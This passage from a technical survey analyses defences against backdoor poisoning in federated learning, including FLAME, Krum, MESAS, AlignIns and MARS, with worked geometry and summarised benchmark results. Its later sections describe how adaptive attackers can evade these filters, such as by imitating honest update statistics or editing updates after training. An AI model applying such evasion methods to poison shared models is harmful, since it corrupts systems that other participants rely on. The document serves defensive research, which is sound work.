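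The full defence hardly improved the filtering. By the same calculation, it rejected only about five of the 80 malicious updates, so clipping and noise must have stopped the backdoor. Nguyen and colleagues explain that making malicious updates resemble honest ones also weakens the attack, so the noise can remove what is left. In a related test, malicious clients added random noise to their models, which changed the cosine distances without weakening the backdoor much. The full defence again reduced the backdoor's success rate to 0%.

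In the alignment test, the malicious clients tried only to get past the filter, so the 0% success rate doesn't show how FLAME would do against an attacker that also prepared for clipping and noise. Fenaux and colleagues report that attackers who saw every honest update broke 13 defences, including FLAME and Krum, with one to four malicious clients out of 20. Few real attackers would know that much, but the result suggests that these defences depend partly on attackers not seeing the honest updates.

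### Whether imitating one distance helps against the other

A small Euclidean distance can imply a small angle. If a malicious update differs from an honest one by at most half the honest update's length, the angle between them is at most 30°. The reverse doesn't hold, since an update in the same direction as the honest one can have any length. The Euclidean limit on the angle also disappears when the difference is as long as the honest update, so a very short update can seem close whatever its direction.

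McGaughey and colleagues tested both kinds of imitation with one malicious client among ten. Imitation by Euclidean distance made the backdoor far more successful against Krum, Multi-Krum and Bulyan, while imitation by cosine similarity made almost no difference. Among rules that use direction, Euclidean imitation made the attack more successful against DAI, which is based on the alignment of updates, but less successful against FoolsGold.

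These results don't settle the question, because the attacker measured closeness to the previous global model, G, rather than to honest updates. If an update is a hundredth as long as G, the cosine distance between the client's whole model and G is at most about 0.00005, whatever the update's direction, so a penalty on that distance gives the attacker little reason to change the update. A penalty on Euclidean distance from G favours short updates, which Krum is known to accept too readily. The tests may therefore measure the effect of shortening updates more than the effect of imitating the directions of honest ones.

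### Honest updates in many dimensions

Honest updates can be almost at right angles to each other. Suppose one update points along the first axis and another has a random direction and length 1. The squares of the second update's d coordinates add up to 1, and no axis is favoured, so each square averages 1/d. The cosine between the two updates is the second update's first coordinate, so its typical size is about 1/√d.

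Two random directions are typically within 6° of a right angle when they have 100 coordinates, and within 0.13° when they have 199,210. In the larger case, about 95% of cosine distances lie between 0.9955 and 1.0045. If honest updates consist mostly of unrelated noise, nearly all the cosine distances between them will be close to 1.

A threshold that works in one system can fail completely in another. If honest pairs have cosines around 0.9, a cosine-distance threshold of 0.5 accepts all of them. If they have cosines around 0.05, the same threshold rejects them all. Raising it to 1 would accept them, but it would also permit angles of up to 90°, so each malicious client could use the full length of its update to push the model perpendicular to the honest direction.

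A cosine distance threshold of 0.97 would separate honest pairs with a cosine similarity of 0.05 from purely random directions, but attackers could get past it by including some of the honest mean in their updates.

Real updates also aren't random in every coordinate. Li and colleagues found that the cosines between single gradients varied widely, which suggests that the noise was concentrated in relatively few directions. Noise spread evenly over hundreds of thousands of coordinates would leave all the cosines very close to their average. With 100 directions, the typical deviation would be 0.1, so some honest pairs would have negative cosines even if the average were 0.05.

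### Why local training can raise or lower agreement

In Li and colleagues' tests with IID data, honest updates were more alike when clients trained for several steps, but *On Large-Cohort Training for Federated Learning* found the opposite when clients held different kinds of data.

With IID data, the part of the gradients that all clients share adds up over K steps while the noise partly cancels. The formula for FoolsGold's running totals also applies, with K steps in place of T rounds. If single gradients from two clients have a cosine of 0.05, the formula gives a cosine of 0.72 between the clients' updates after 50 steps. It assumes that the shared part stays the same during local training, so it is only a rough guide.

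With non-IID data, each client also has a consistent direction of its own, which adds up as fast as the direction all clients share. More steps then remove the noise but not the differences between clients' directions. A client that trains long enough may finish learning what it has in common with the others and spend the remaining steps fitting its own data, which makes its update less similar to theirs. Li and colleagues likewise found that 50-step updates were less alike on non-IID data.

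### Why unusual honest clients look malicious

Suppose eight honest clients have similar data, and their updates have pairwise cosines of 0.5. A ninth honest client has unusual data, and its update has a cosine of 0.05 with each of the eight, while an attacker's update has a cosine of 0.4 with each of them. The cosine distances from the main group are then 0.95 for the ninth client and 0.6 for the attacker. Any threshold loose enough to accept the ninth client also accepts the attacker, and a threshold of 0.7 accepts the attacker but rejects the ninth client. The server can't determine from cosine distance whether an update differs from the others because of unusual data or malice.

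Che and colleagues point out that, for the same reason, systems that use cosine similarity to measure each client's contribution are unfair to clients with rare features.

Nguyen and colleagues measured how non-IID data affect FLAME's filter by dividing CIFAR-10 clients into ten groups, one for each image class. They varied the share of each client's images that belonged to its group's class from 0% to 100%. At low shares, every update the filter accepted was honest. At very high shares, the filter didn't detect the poisoned models, but the full defence still kept the backdoor's success rate at 0%.

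The extra noise FLAME added lowered ordinary accuracy slightly, from 91.9% at a share of 60% to 91.0% at 100%. Nguyen and colleagues measured this in a round close to convergence, when one bad round has little effect on accuracy. Accuracy could fall further if the filter made the same mistakes throughout training.

### Why angles lose information late in training

Late in training, the part that honest updates share can shrink faster than their individual noise, and their angles then lose information.

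If the shared part has length g and each client's noise has length s, and the noise is unrelated between clients, the cosine between two honest updates is

ρ = g² / (g² + s²)

The cosine is 0.5 when g equals s, 0.2 when g is half of s, and 0.01 when g is a tenth of s. Over this range, the length of an update falls by only 29%, from 1.41s to 1.005s, so the server can't tell from length alone how informative the angles still are.

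When data are non-IID, honest clients with conflicting data may keep sending long updates that cancel in the average. If n updates have equal length and add up to zero, their average pairwise cosine is −1/(n − 1), or −0.11 for ten clients. A typical honest pair is then more than 90° apart, even without noise.

### The argument in *Secure-CHG*

Che and colleagues argue that defences based on either distance fail late in training. They assume that honest updates become zero-mean random noise and that attackers send updates of about the same length. They reason that the Euclidean distance between a malicious and an honest update then has the same order of magnitude as that between two honest updates, and that the average update becomes too noisy to serve as a reference for cosine distance.

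The Euclidean argument holds if the malicious update has the same length as typical honest noise and an unrelated direction, because the expected squared distances are then equal. Having the same order of magnitude is not enough, because high dimensionality makes distances very predictable. Che and colleagues say it also makes the two groups overlap as much as possible. But with 199,210 coordinates of equal, independent noise, squared distances typically vary by only about 0.3%, so a malicious update 5% longer than the honest ones would be easy to detect because its squared distances would be about 5% larger. Attackers can hide more easily in practice because honest updates differ in length, which this model leaves out.

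Their cosine argument contains a mistake that doesn't affect its conclusion. They say that about half of all clients, honest or malicious, would have a negative cosine with the average update, but that average includes each client's own update. With ten unrelated updates of equal length, each has a cosine of about 1/√10, or 0.32, with the average, so almost none are negative. A filter that rejects negative cosines would therefore accept nearly every client. It would still fail to separate honest from malicious updates, since both would have about the same cosine.

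Colluding attackers can have higher cosine similarity to the average update than honest clients do. If eight of ten updates are honest but unrelated noise and the other two are malicious and identical, the honest cosines with the average are about 0.29 and the malicious ones about 0.58. A rule that rejects updates with low cosines would reject honest clients first. Comparing clients in pairs would catch the two identical updates only if the rule flags updates that are too similar.

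Che and colleagues' mislabelling test gives limited support to this theory. Two of the ten clients labelled dogs as cats, and the attack's success rate late in training was 47.1% with plain averaging, 42.0% with Multi-Krum and 33.1% with their own statistical filters, which examine the updates' directions. The support is limited because the filters helped somewhat, and because the malicious clients only changed labels, whereas the theory assumes they try to resemble honest noise. The results also don't include how often a model trained without an attack mistakes dogs for cats, so some of these errors may be unrelated to the attack.

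The theory also applies only to comparisons within a single round. Adding up each client's updates over many rounds could in principle still reveal a consistent malicious direction. FoolsGold adds up updates in this way, but it made little difference in Che and colleagues' backdoor test. Over rounds 31 to 80, the backdoor succeeded 23.0% of the time with FoolsGold and 23.4% with plain averaging.

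## Defences that combine angle, length and other measures

A server that checks several properties of each update forces an attacker to satisfy several limits at once. This helps only if the attacker can't easily meet them all together, and each extra limit can also exclude honest clients.

### What a second measure adds

Very different pairs of updates can be the same Euclidean distance apart. Both (0, 1) and (2.41, 0) are 1.41 from (1, 0), although the first is at right angles to it and the second points the same way. Cosine distance distinguishes these two but ignores length.

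If the server limits both distances, it rejects a greatly scaled-up honest update because its Euclidean distance is too large, and a short, reversed one because its cosine distance is too large. The attack from A Little Is Enough can still pass, because its updates can be closer to the honest updates by both measures than the honest updates are to one another.

If the server averages the measures, an attacker can offset a bad result on one with a good result on another. For example, a scaled Euclidean distance of 0.1 and a cosine distance of 0.9 average to 0.5, the same as two distances of 0.5. Setting a separate limit for each measure prevents this.

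### Three measures weighted by their covariance

Huang, Li and colleagues, in *Multi-metrics adaptively identifies backdoors in Federated learning* (2023), compute three numbers for each client:

x_i = ( ||u_i||_1, ||u_i||, cos(W_i, G) )

The first is the update's Manhattan length, the sum of the absolute values of its coordinates. The second is its Euclidean length, and the third compares the client's whole model with G. For each number, the server adds up the absolute differences between client i and every other client. This gives a vector s_i of three totals, which are large if the client is unusual. The client's score is

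δ_i = √( s_iᵀ C⁻¹ s_i )

where C is the covariance matrix of the totals across clients. The server drops a fixed share of clients with the highest scores and averages the rest.

Multiplying by C⁻¹, a step called whitening, puts the measures on one scale and gives less weight to evidence they share. Suppose two measures each have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.9. A client whose totals are both 3 gets a score of 3.1, while a client with totals of 3 and 0 gets 6.9. The second client's score is higher because the two measures rarely differ this much.

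For the same Euclidean length, an update can have a much smaller Manhattan length when the change is concentrated in a few parameters. An update of Euclidean length 1 has Manhattan length 100 if it is spread evenly over 10,000 parameters, but only 10 if it is spread evenly over 100.

Huang and colleagues tested each combination on non-IID CIFAR-10 data. In the projected gradient descent (PGD) attack, the attacker keeps its model within a fixed Euclidean distance of G. The edge-case version also uses rare inputs that honest clients are unlikely to have. The table gives the percentage of backdoored inputs on which the attack succeeded.

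| Measures | Model replacement | PGD | Edge-case PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 64.8 | 14.4 | 55.1 |
| Manhattan | 0.6 | 25.6 | 64.8 |
| Euclidean | 0.6 | 17.8 | 54.1 |
| Cosine | 2.2 | 30.0 | 66.8 |
| Manhattan and Euclidean | 1.1 | 28.6 | 67.4 |
| Manhattan and cosine | 1.7 | 23.7 | 6.6 |
| Cosine and Euclidean | 0.6 | 16.1 | 63.8 |
| All three | 0.6 | 0.6 | 3.1 |

Any single measure was enough to defend against model replacement, but against PGD only the full set did better than no defence. The weighting mattered as much as the choice of measures. When Huang and colleagues divided each measure by its maximum instead of whitening the measures, the edge-case PGD attack succeeded 62.2% of the time.

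The defence did much worse in a later test by Xu, Zhang and Hu (2025), who proposed a competing method in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning via Direction Alignment Inspection*. They ran three other backdoor attacks on IID CIFAR-10 data with 20% of clients malicious. On average, the attacks succeeded 61.1% of the time against the three-measure defence and 61.7% of the time against plain averaging.

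None of the three numbers measures the angle between two clients' updates, so a client could reverse an update that is at right angles to G without changing its score.

### The argument from high dimension

Huang and colleagues argue that Euclidean distance becomes meaningless with many parameters and that Manhattan distance holds up better. They rely on two results about random points with d coordinates. As d grows, the nearest and furthest points become almost equally far away, relative to the distances themselves. The absolute gap between the nearest and furthest grows in proportion to

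d^(1/k − 1/2)

where k is 1 for Manhattan distance and 2 for Euclidean distance. The Manhattan gap therefore grows with √d, while the Euclidean gap stays about constant.

But Manhattan distances also grow faster, in proportion to d instead of √d. Relative to the typical distance, both gaps shrink at the same rate, 1/√d. If the coordinates are independent and normally distributed, the standard deviation for 199,210 parameters is 0.17% of the mean for Manhattan distance and 0.16% for Euclidean distance. Multiplying every Euclidean distance by √d would produce the same growing gap without adding any information, and whitening would remove the factor of √d.

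The results also describe points from a single distribution, whereas a filter has to separate honest updates from malicious ones. A better reason to use Manhattan distance is that comparing it with Euclidean distance shows how concentrated an update is.

### MESAS and its six statistics

MESAS, by Krauß and Dmitrienko, computes six statistics for each client, both for the whole model and for each layer:

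| Statistic | What it measures | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| COS | Cosine distance between the client's model and G | An unusual angle to G |
| EUCL | Euclidean distance from G | An enlarged update |
| COUNT | Number of parameters that increased | A different direction at the same angle to G |
| VAR | Variance of the parameters | An unusual spread of values |
| MAX | Largest change to any parameter | A few extreme changes |
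| MIN | Smallest change other than zero | Unusually small or large minimum changes |

For each statistic, the server finds the median and compares the clients above it with those below. If all clients are honest, their distances from the median should be similar on both sides. Three statistical tests check whether the two sides have the same mean, variance and overall distribution, and a fourth looks for outliers beyond three standard deviations. If any result is significant, the server splits the values into two clusters and marks the clients in the smaller one. It then removes all marked clients and repeats the process until no test is significant.

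Krauß and Dmitrienko tested MESAS on CIFAR-10 with nine malicious clients among 20. The table gives the backdoor's success rate in percent. In the second row, attackers made their updates match the Euclidean lengths of honest updates. In the third row, clients held random mixtures of classes, and some had no examples of certain classes.

| Setting | No defence | FLAME | FLTrust | MESAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
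| IID data | 42.9 | 79.2 | 23.1 | 1.9 |
| IID data, matched lengths | 83.7 | 84.5 | 74.7 | 1.9 |
| Very uneven data | 77.4 | 79.2 | 81.6 | 2.4 |

MESAS also kept the success rates of five other backdoors below 4%, though two of these barely worked even without a defence. But against a backdoor planted without changing any labels, MESAS rejected nine of the 11 honest clients. The backdoor still failed because the two remaining updates were honest. Krauß and Dmitrienko attribute the rejections to an honest outlier in a round with almost as many malicious clients as honest ones. Against another backdoor, MESAS rejected five honest clients.

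The test for symmetry around the median can also be misleading when there is no attack. If a few honest clients with more data send much longer updates, the lengths above the median will be more spread out than those below it.

### Choosing a group of clients by a blended distance

Krum scores each client separately. Ferenczi and colleagues instead choose a whole group at once, using a variable x_i that is 1 if the server accepts client i and 0 if it doesn't. Their objective contains products x_i x_j, which makes it a quadratic optimisation problem. For 100 clients, they blend the two distances equally:

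D_ij = 0.5 e_ij/e_max + 0.5 c_ij

where e_max is the largest Euclidean distance in the round. The first version uses this blend only when Euclidean Krum scores don't separate accepted from rejected clients clearly, and otherwise uses Multi-Krum. The second version also checks cosine scores, penalises pairs of clients that are suspiciously close, and settles disagreements with Multi-Krum by a vote.

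Ferenczi and colleagues tested both versions for five rounds on MNIST with 20 malicious clients. All methods classified every client correctly under four of the six attacks. The other two attacks were variants of A Little Is Enough that make large changes to some coordinates and leave the rest at the honest mean. The table gives the percentage of clients each method classified correctly.

| Attack | Multi-Krum | Blended distance | Blend, penalty and vote |
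|---|---|---|---|
| Changes to about 20% of coordinates | 80.4 | 80.0 | 85.2 |
| Changes to the most variable 5% | 72.0 | 80.0 | 95.2 |

Each method accepts exactly 80 clients, so accepting a malicious client means rejecting an honest one. An accuracy of 80% therefore means ten of the 20 malicious clients were accepted. In the first attack, the blend did no better than Multi-Krum, and the full method still accepted an average of 7.4 malicious clients per round.

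Ferenczi and colleagues did not compare the same optimisation using Euclidean distance alone, cosine distance alone and a blend of the two, so their tests don't show what the second distance contributes. In their tests with 15 clients, they compared optimisation using only cosine distance with Multi-Krum using Euclidean distance, so both the distance and the selection rule differed.

The selection rule seems to matter a lot. When three of the 15 clients sent random noise, the cosine version accepted all three in every round, although noise is nearly at right angles to every other update. The printed formula, which minimises the total distance between accepted and rejected clients, would explain this. Suppose honest clients are at cosine distance c from each other and noise is at distance 1 from everyone. Rejecting the three noisy clients gives a total of 36, while rejecting three honest clients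 gives 27c + 9, which is smaller whenever c is below 1.

### Agreement of signs

AlignIns, by Xu and colleagues, checks the direction of each client's update in two ways. The server first calculates the cosine between the update and G. It then finds the majority sign of each coordinate across all updates, and calculates how many of the 30% of coordinates that the client changed most have that sign. The server rejects a client if either result is more than one standard deviation above or below the median, and clips the updates that remain.

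Signs can reveal changes that barely affect the angle. Suppose each honest update is (10, 1, 1) followed by seven values of 0.1, and an attacker reverses the signs of the second and third coordinates. The attacker's cosine distance from an honest update is only 0.04, but just one of its three largest coordinates has the majority sign, compared with all three for an honest client. Counting signs helps only when the coordinates differ in size. If they all had the same absolute value, the cosine distance between two updates would be exactly twice the share of differing signs, so counting signs would add no information.

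Xu and colleagues tested the parts of AlignIns against a fixed-trigger backdoor on CIFAR-10. The table gives the attack's success rate in percent.

| Checks | IID data | Non-IID data |
|---|---|---|
| Signs only | 2.9 | 94.1 |
| Cosine with G only | 3.8 | 77.6 |
| Both | 2.0 | 47.0 |
| Both, then clipping | 2.4 | 1.7 |

Either check was enough with IID data, but with non-IID data the attack still succeeded almost half the time against both together, and most of the remaining improvement came from clipping. The table has no result for clipping alone, so it doesn't show whether the directional checks were necessary. Results may also vary between runs. When the sign check covered the largest 50% of coordinates instead of 30%, the success rate without clipping rose to 77.9%, but at 70% it fell to 61.8%.

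Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks via Alignment Checking in Model-Contrastive Federated Learning*, try to make honest updates more alike before the server checks them. They add a term to the clients' training that pulls each model's internal representation of an input towards that of the global model. The server then checks each update's average cosine with the others and its agreement with the majority signs, including signs from earlier rounds. Malicious clients can ignore the added term, but they should be easier to spot when honest clients agree more. The term may also limit how much honest clients with unusual data can learn from that data.

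### Scoring neurons instead of comparing updates

Wan, Ning and colleagues (2025) argue in *MARS* that lengths and angles are too weakly related to whether a model contains a backdoor. They tested 3DFed, an attack that disguises its updates and adds decoys, with four malicious clients among 20. The malicious updates could be shorter than the honest ones. Their cosines with honest updates were about −0.08, well within the range for pairs of honest updates, one of which had a cosine of −0.54 and another 0.77.

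MARS estimates how much adding a trigger to an input could change each neuron's output. The server can't measure this change directly because it has neither the inputs nor the trigger. It therefore uses the neuron's Lipschitz constant, which limits how much the output can change for a given change in the input. The server can calculate this constant from the model's parameters. A high value is only indirect evidence of a backdoor, because a neuron without a backdoor can also be sensitive to changes in its input.

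The server collects the highest 5% of these scores in each layer and compares clients by Wasserstein distance. For two lists of equal length, this means sorting both and averaging the absolute differences. Wan and colleagues illustrate it with two backdoored models, A = (1, 2, 3, 4, 5) and B = (5, 5, 3, 2, 2), and an honest one, H = (1, 1, 1, 1, 1):

| Distance | A and B | A and H | B and H |
|---|---|---|---|
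| Euclidean | 6.16 | 5.48 | 6.16 |
| Cosine | 0.31 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Wasserstein | 0.40 | 2.00 | 2.40 |

Only Wasserstein distance places the two backdoored models, A and B, closest together, because it compares the lists of scores after sorting them. If the server sorted the lists first, A and B would also be closest by Euclidean distance, at 1.41, and by cosine distance, at 0.01. Sorting makes sense for these scores because different clients may hide the same backdoor in different neurons. Sorting the updates themselves would not work, since rearranging their coordinates produces a different model.

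MARS next splits the clients into two groups and keeps the group with lower scores, or both groups if they are similar. Against 3DFed on non-IID CIFAR-10 data, it rejected every malicious client and no honest ones. The attack succeeded 9.9% of the time, compared with 96.8% under plain averaging and 97.5% under FLAME. A clean model would probably also score near 10%, since about a tenth of the test images belong to the target class.

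### How extra checks affect honest clients

If each check rejects 5% of honest updates, six independent checks together reject 26%. If all six always reject the same updates, the total stays at 5%, but five of the checks are redundant. A new check adds protection only if it rejects updates that the others accept, and some of those updates will come from honest clients.

The measures in these defences overlap a great deal. For short updates, COS and EUCL in MESAS both mostly reflect length, as do the second and third numbers of Huang and colleagues. If an update's coordinates are normally distributed, its Manhattan length is almost exactly a fixed multiple of its Euclidean length (about 356 for 199,210 parameters). Whitening gives great weight to small departures from these relationships, which can expose a disguised attack but can also flag an honest client whose data changes only a few parameters.

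Thresholds determine how many honest clients the server rejects. If AlignIns's two scores were normally distributed and independent, its limit of one standard deviation would reject 32% of honest clients on each check and 53% overall. On IID CIFAR-10 data without an attack, AlignIns reached 88.6% accuracy, compared with 89.5% for plain averaging, so rejecting many clients may do little harm when their data is similar. Accuracy could fall further with non-IID data.

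Ferenczi and colleagues treat the closest 10% of pairs as suspicious. With 100 clients, that is 495 of 4,950 pairs. If 20 of those clients are malicious, only 190 pairs consist of two attackers, so at least 305 of the suspicious pairs include an honest client. Pairs near the threshold get only a small penalty, but the method also has two routing thresholds, a penalty weight and a blending weight to set. MESAS uses significance levels instead of fixed limits on its statistics, and Krauß and Dmitrienko say these levels may have to change for new tasks.

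### Attackers who know the defence

Krauß and Dmitrienko trained attackers specifically to get past MESAS, extending constrain-and-scale with a separate penalty for each statistic:

L = αL_task + (1 − α)(λ_1L_1 + λ_2L_2 + …)

The weights λ bring the penalties to the same scale, so that the small ones still affect training. The attackers could imitate honest values of COS, EUCL, MIN and MAX at the same time, but VAR and COUNT then revealed them. In a few experiments they also matched VAR, but ordinary accuracy fell sharply. They never matched COUNT, because counting increases involves a sign function whose gradient is zero almost everywhere, so training can't optimise it.

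An attacker may be able to get around this by editing the update after training. Suppose the update has 199,210 normally distributed coordinates, and the attacker changes the 10,000 negative ones nearest zero to tiny positive numbers. COUNT rises by 10,000, but the edit's length is 1.6% of the update's, and it rotates the update by about 1°. The attacker would also have to avoid an unusual MIN and repeat the adjustment in each layer, but neither seems difficult for an attacker who knows the honest values.

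Wan and colleagues tested MARS against an attacker that trains with a penalty on the neuron scores MARS uses. With a penalty weight of up to 0.01, MARS still detected every malicious client. At 0.05, the malicious scores fell below the honest ones. Because MARS keeps the group with lower scores, it accepted the malicious group and rejected 97.5% of honest clients, and the backdoor succeeded every time. A modified version that keeps the larger group withstood the attack at every weight tested, but it needs an honest majority. The original had worked with 95% of clients malicious, so neither version handles both this attack and a malicious majority. The attacker only tried to lower its scores, and a penalty for differing from the honest distribution would be a harder test of the modified version.

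The evidence for the other gains is weaker in this respect. Huang and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the defence, but the attacks in their comparison aren't trained against its combined score. Xu and colleagues use standard attacks in their main comparisons and consider attacks tailored to AlignIns only in an appendix. Ferenczi and colleagues leave attacks on their closeness penalty to future work. An attacker could try to evade that penalty by varying the malicious updates, as sybils could against CONTRA.
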